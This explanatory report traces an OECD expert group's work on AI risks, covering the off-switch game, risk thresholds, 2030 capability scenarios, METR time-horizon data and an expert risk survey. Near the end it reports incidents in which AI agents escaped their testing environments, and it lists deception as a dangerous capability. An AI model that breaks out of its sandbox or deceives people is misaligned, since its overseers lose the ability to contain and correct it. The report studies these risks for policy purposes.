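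Uncertainty about its objective gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot estimates an 80% chance that an action is worth +10 to its owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, and the owner blocks the action only when it would harm her, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting. The benefit also depends on the owner's judgment. If she mistakenly blocked half of the good actions, the expected value of waiting would drop to 4, the same as acting at once.

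In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published the statement. Russell signed both documents before the group first met, and its members later failed to agree on the kind of moratorium the letter called for.

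He made the case for international action in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he separated the technical task of building safe systems from the task of ensuring that "only those systems get built". He said global coordination was essential for the second task because the harms cross borders, and he named psychological damage to the next generation and the loss of human control altogether. On the panel that followed, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that "occasionally we should slow down", and even pause, to test and audit systems. Cormann was talking about building public trust, and he did not mention extinction.

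Rossi has concentrated on making AI systems respect human values while they work for people. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), by Noothigattu, Bouneffouf, Mattei and colleagues, including Rossi, tests one method on the video game Pac-Man. The game rewards players for eating ghosts, but the researchers' system learned to avoid eating them from examples of play in which Pac-Man did not. A separate component decided at each moment whether to play for points or follow this learned constraint. The system ate few ghosts and still scored well. Like Russell, the researchers had the machine learn values from human behaviour, but they used those values to limit how it pursued an ordinary goal, whereas he would make it uncertain about the goal itself.

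The other part of her approach is human-machine collaboration. Her employer, IBM, says in its published principles that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. On this view, a good system improves a doctor's or a recruiter's decisions and leaves the person responsible for them. That would help with the hiring tool, provided the recruiter questions its scores. It would do less to prevent loss of control, because companies have a strong incentive to remove the person once the system works faster alone.

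In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research by a panel that Rossi led and Russell served on. The panel surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI, yet about 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems.

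These are the respondents' views, not necessarily Rossi's, and they date from early 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then. Someone can doubt that one method will lead to AGI without believing that AGI would be safe. Russell, for example, has long criticised the reliance on scaling but still considers loss of control a serious danger.

The group's records reveal less about Schönstein. According to the OECD, in November 2024 he reviewed the first year's work, announced the forthcoming report and said the group would turn to studying particular priorities in detail. These remarks concern procedure and do not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. But he signed the launch post, which shows that he considered risks from AGI a proper subject for the group.

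Russell and Rossi have both spent years researching how to make AI systems respect human values. They differ mainly in emphasis. In New Delhi, Russell focused on preventing anyone, anywhere, from building unsafe systems, which would require regulators with the power to ban them. Rossi's work is more about designing systems that behave well alongside their users, and companies can do much of that without waiting for a treaty.

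## What has the group done since, and how does its ranking compare with later evidence?

The Expert Group met on 14 November 2024, the day the 2024 report came out, to decide what to do next. Yuko Harayama, who headed GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo, presented three possible projects for 2025: a framework for classifying agentic AI, a study of red lines in high-risk industries, and a collection of methods for building safe systems. According to the OECD, members broadly agreed that the group should concentrate on strategic foresight, which it did better than others. They wanted scenarios of how AI's abilities might develop, and then of what those abilities would mean for fields such as healthcare and education. The OECD had already used the group's first-year scenarios as a key input to a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on the future of AI governance.

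### The survey on risk thresholds

Members also heard the preliminary results of an OECD survey on risk thresholds, the set levels at which extra duties or limits apply to an AI system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The survey had 166 participants from the OECD's wider network of AI experts, and another 45 people took part in a public consultation.

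Participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes need different kinds of threshold. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, that regulators can enforce, and that will stay useful as the technology changes. Thresholds based on computing power have trouble staying useful. Hobbs and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained at the threshold, a developer could match it with an eighth of the computing power, and the new model would escape the extra duties.

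A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem, but participants pointed to a lack of reliable ways to measure capabilities or estimate risks. They also disagreed about what should happen when a system crosses a threshold.

Some members of the Expert Group doubted that thresholds are always the right tool. They thought a threshold makes sense where danger rises steeply above some value, as it does with a car's speed, but may not elsewhere. Some also distinguished the size of a risk, which researchers can study, from how much risk a society should accept, which is a value judgment on which experts have no special authority.

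### The 2025 projects

On 17 March 2025 the group launched two projects, one on agentic AI and one on AI capabilities, with sub-groups so that members could contribute more. An Anthropic employee demonstrated how the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model could help congressional staff analyse legislation and draft laws. Rossi then distinguished three kinds of agent action: changing something in the world, such as by transferring money; consulting sources and using tools; and choosing which processes or resources to use.

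Members worried about errors that build up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Members wanted people to review an agent's work at critical points. They also asked whether users or developers should be liable for what it does. One expert questioned whether "agentic AI" is a coherent category, since engineers build such systems in very different ways.

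For the capabilities project, Schönstein proposed four scenarios, from a plateau to transformative advances, with an assessment of how likely each was. According to the OECD's summary, members questioned the target year of 2035 because policymakers needed to know what might happen by 2030. Some wanted the scenarios to cover politics, economics and how well AI systems are aligned with human values. Others warned that too many variables would make the scenarios impossible to compare. The proposed compromise was to start with technical capabilities and leave the wider context for later.

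In that summary, the OECD did not mention the earlier plans for the forecasting exercise with Hypermind or for a paper on what AI governance could learn by analogy from other fields. Neither seems to have been central to the group's work by then.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The capabilities project led to the paper that Hobbs and colleagues published on 3 February 2026. They used evidence available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts, including Russell and Bengio. The Expert Group reviewed the scenarios, and OECD staff refined them in response.

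| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel | Length of software task at 50% success, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much like those of 2025, and in need of detailed instructions and checking | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s | 2 days |
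| Progress Continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, within bounds that people set | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chips' computing power | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Equal or superior to people in most or all cognitive abilities | Falling cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 | Over 1 month |

Each task length is the time a human expert would need. A day in the table is 24 hours, so 24 days means 576 hours of human work, or more than three months at 40 hours a week.

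The paper also describes each scenario with nine OECD indicators, which cover abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. Each is scored from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In Progress Accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven indicators and 4 on the two for robotics and physical tasks. A variant of that scenario defines AGI as at least human level on all nine. This partly addresses members' complaint in 2024 that the term had no agreed definition, because people who disagree about how likely AGI is can use the same test for it.

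The evidence was especially mixed on whether AI would speed up its own development. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found that programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers believed they had worked faster.

Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out any of the four scenarios. They also dropped the plan to estimate likelihoods, which leaves a ministry without guidance on how to divide its spending between preparing for a plateau and preparing for human-level AI. They came closest to a central estimate when they reported that the experts they consulted expected performance in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues, with low confidence.

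The OECD writes on its page for *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* that the 2026 scenarios paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. This is evidence of that paper's influence, but not of the 2024 report's. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is a similar exercise. It groups its five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, and has no separate group for a stall.

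### How fast AI has actually moved

The task lengths in the OECD's scenarios come from work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. The human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

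METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of only 26 minutes. Hobbs and colleagues use 137 for the 50% horizon in a table but print 217 in their text, probably by mistake.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 post, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours at 50% success. That is more than half of what Progress Slows foresees for mid-2030. It is fairer to compare the figure with what each scenario implies for November 2026. Progress Continues assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months. The METR post came about 15.5 months, or 2.2 doublings, after GPT-5's release, so starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, the scenario implies a horizon of about 10.5 hours (137 minutes ×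 2^2.2). The table applies the same method to the other scenarios.

| Assumption from August 2025 | 50% horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls: one more doubling, then a plateau | Under 5 hours |
| Progress Slows: each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 9 hours |
| Progress Continues: a doubling every seven months | About 11 hours |
| Progress Accelerates: each doubling is 10% faster than the last | About 12 hours |
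| Kinniment and colleagues' estimate for public models | Up to 27 hours |

On this measure, AI has advanced faster than even the fastest scenario, mainly because the scenario assumed a seven-month doubling time, which is a long-run average. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for the period since 2023. Starting from GPT-5, that pace gives a time horizon of about 28 hours in November 2026, very close to the result. The OECD paper came out a few days after METR's update, but it only covered evidence up to October.

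The close match is partly luck, because METR had meanwhile added longer and harder tasks. Estimates of horizons this long are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released early in the year, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours.

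The 27-hour estimate is not comparable with the OECD's main chart, which shows horizons at 80% success. If GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes grew by the same factor as its 50% horizon does in the Progress Continues scenario, it would be about 110 hours in mid-2030, compared with 576 hours at 50%. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who cannot check every result.

AI's progress on software tasks therefore rules out a stall that began in 2025, but not a later one. It does not show that AI is on course for everything in the Progress Accelerates scenario, which also requires human-level creativity and social skill. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker where judgment matters. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The experts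 interviewed for the OECD paper had predicted this unevenness, expecting quick gains in mathematics and programming and slower ones in open-ended work whose results are hard to check.

### A second ranking of the risks

The closest test of the 2024 ranking is a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from a list by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. 214 participants completed all three rounds.

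The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

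These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions | Nearest of the OECD's ten risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | Misaligned objectives, in part |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Competitive race dynamics |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Cyberattacks |
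| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Concentration of power |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Manipulation, disinformation and fraud, in part |

Their order means little, since the average scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The overlap with the OECD's list is more informative, because two groups of experts, questioned about two years apart and in different ways, both gave priority to cyberattacks, races between developers and concentrated power. The 2024 list is therefore unlikely to be just a product of the OECD's questionnaire. But both groups consisted largely of people who work on AI and its risks, so they may share blind spots. The clearest difference between the lists is that the OECD's ten risks don't include weapons.

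Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. A sufficiently large financial loss also counts as a catastrophe, so a 10% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 10% chance of a million deaths. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

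The probabilities cannot confirm or refute the OECD's importance scores, because the OECD had asked how much governments should focus on each item. A member could give opacity a 9 because it hides other problems, but think it very unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Experts in the 2025 survey gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, yet someone could score it low for importance in AI policy if they thought existing energy and water laws were the best way to deal with it.

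Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was, so they have no equivalent of the OECD's actionability score. The drop from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics suggests experts think ordinary precautions would help a lot. But a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and the experts may have imagined different precautions.

### Two of the risks in 2026

By late 2026, evidence about misaligned objectives no longer came only from surveys. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026 by three researchers writing in their own names, describes recent incidents in which AI agents from several leading developers escaped their testing environments. Developers use these environments to keep an agent's mistakes from affecting anything outside. The incidents are relevant to loss of control, the item that split the Expert Group in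 2023, because the agents exceeded limits people had set for them. They do not show that an agent would resist being switched off, but they are the kind of intermediate evidence that was scarce when members argued over whether the danger was speculative.

The post argues that governments should act even when they cannot estimate a risk's probability. It recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to adapt. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without its computers is safer whether a criminal, an AI agent or a faulty update causes the failure.

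Race dynamics are harder to observe, because a company rarely announces that it has skipped a test. The best recent evidence is indirect. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow quickly, and a developer that delays for safety testing falls further behind.

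Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Withholding the details may slow the race, but it also prevents outsiders from checking METR's conclusions. Two of the OECD's ten policy priorities, disclosure and reducing race dynamics, therefore conflict to some extent.

### Red lines since the report

The European Union has gone furthest in setting the kind of red lines the OECD called for. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring and most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. The EU adopted the law before the OECD published its report, so the report did not lead to the bans.

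At the November 2024 meeting, one expert called red lines timely because officials would have to work out how the bans apply in practice. The expert also warned that a ban can block useful applications. The EU law makes some exceptions for such applications. For example, its ban on emotion recognition at work and school does not apply to systems used for medical or safety reasons.

The bans mostly cover what people do with AI. They would stop an employer from monitoring workers' moods, but they contain no rule against an agent leaving its test environment. Such a rule would have to apply to the system's own behaviour, and regulators would need a reliable way to test for that behaviour before release. Participants in the thresholds survey had identified the same gap in measurement two years earlier.
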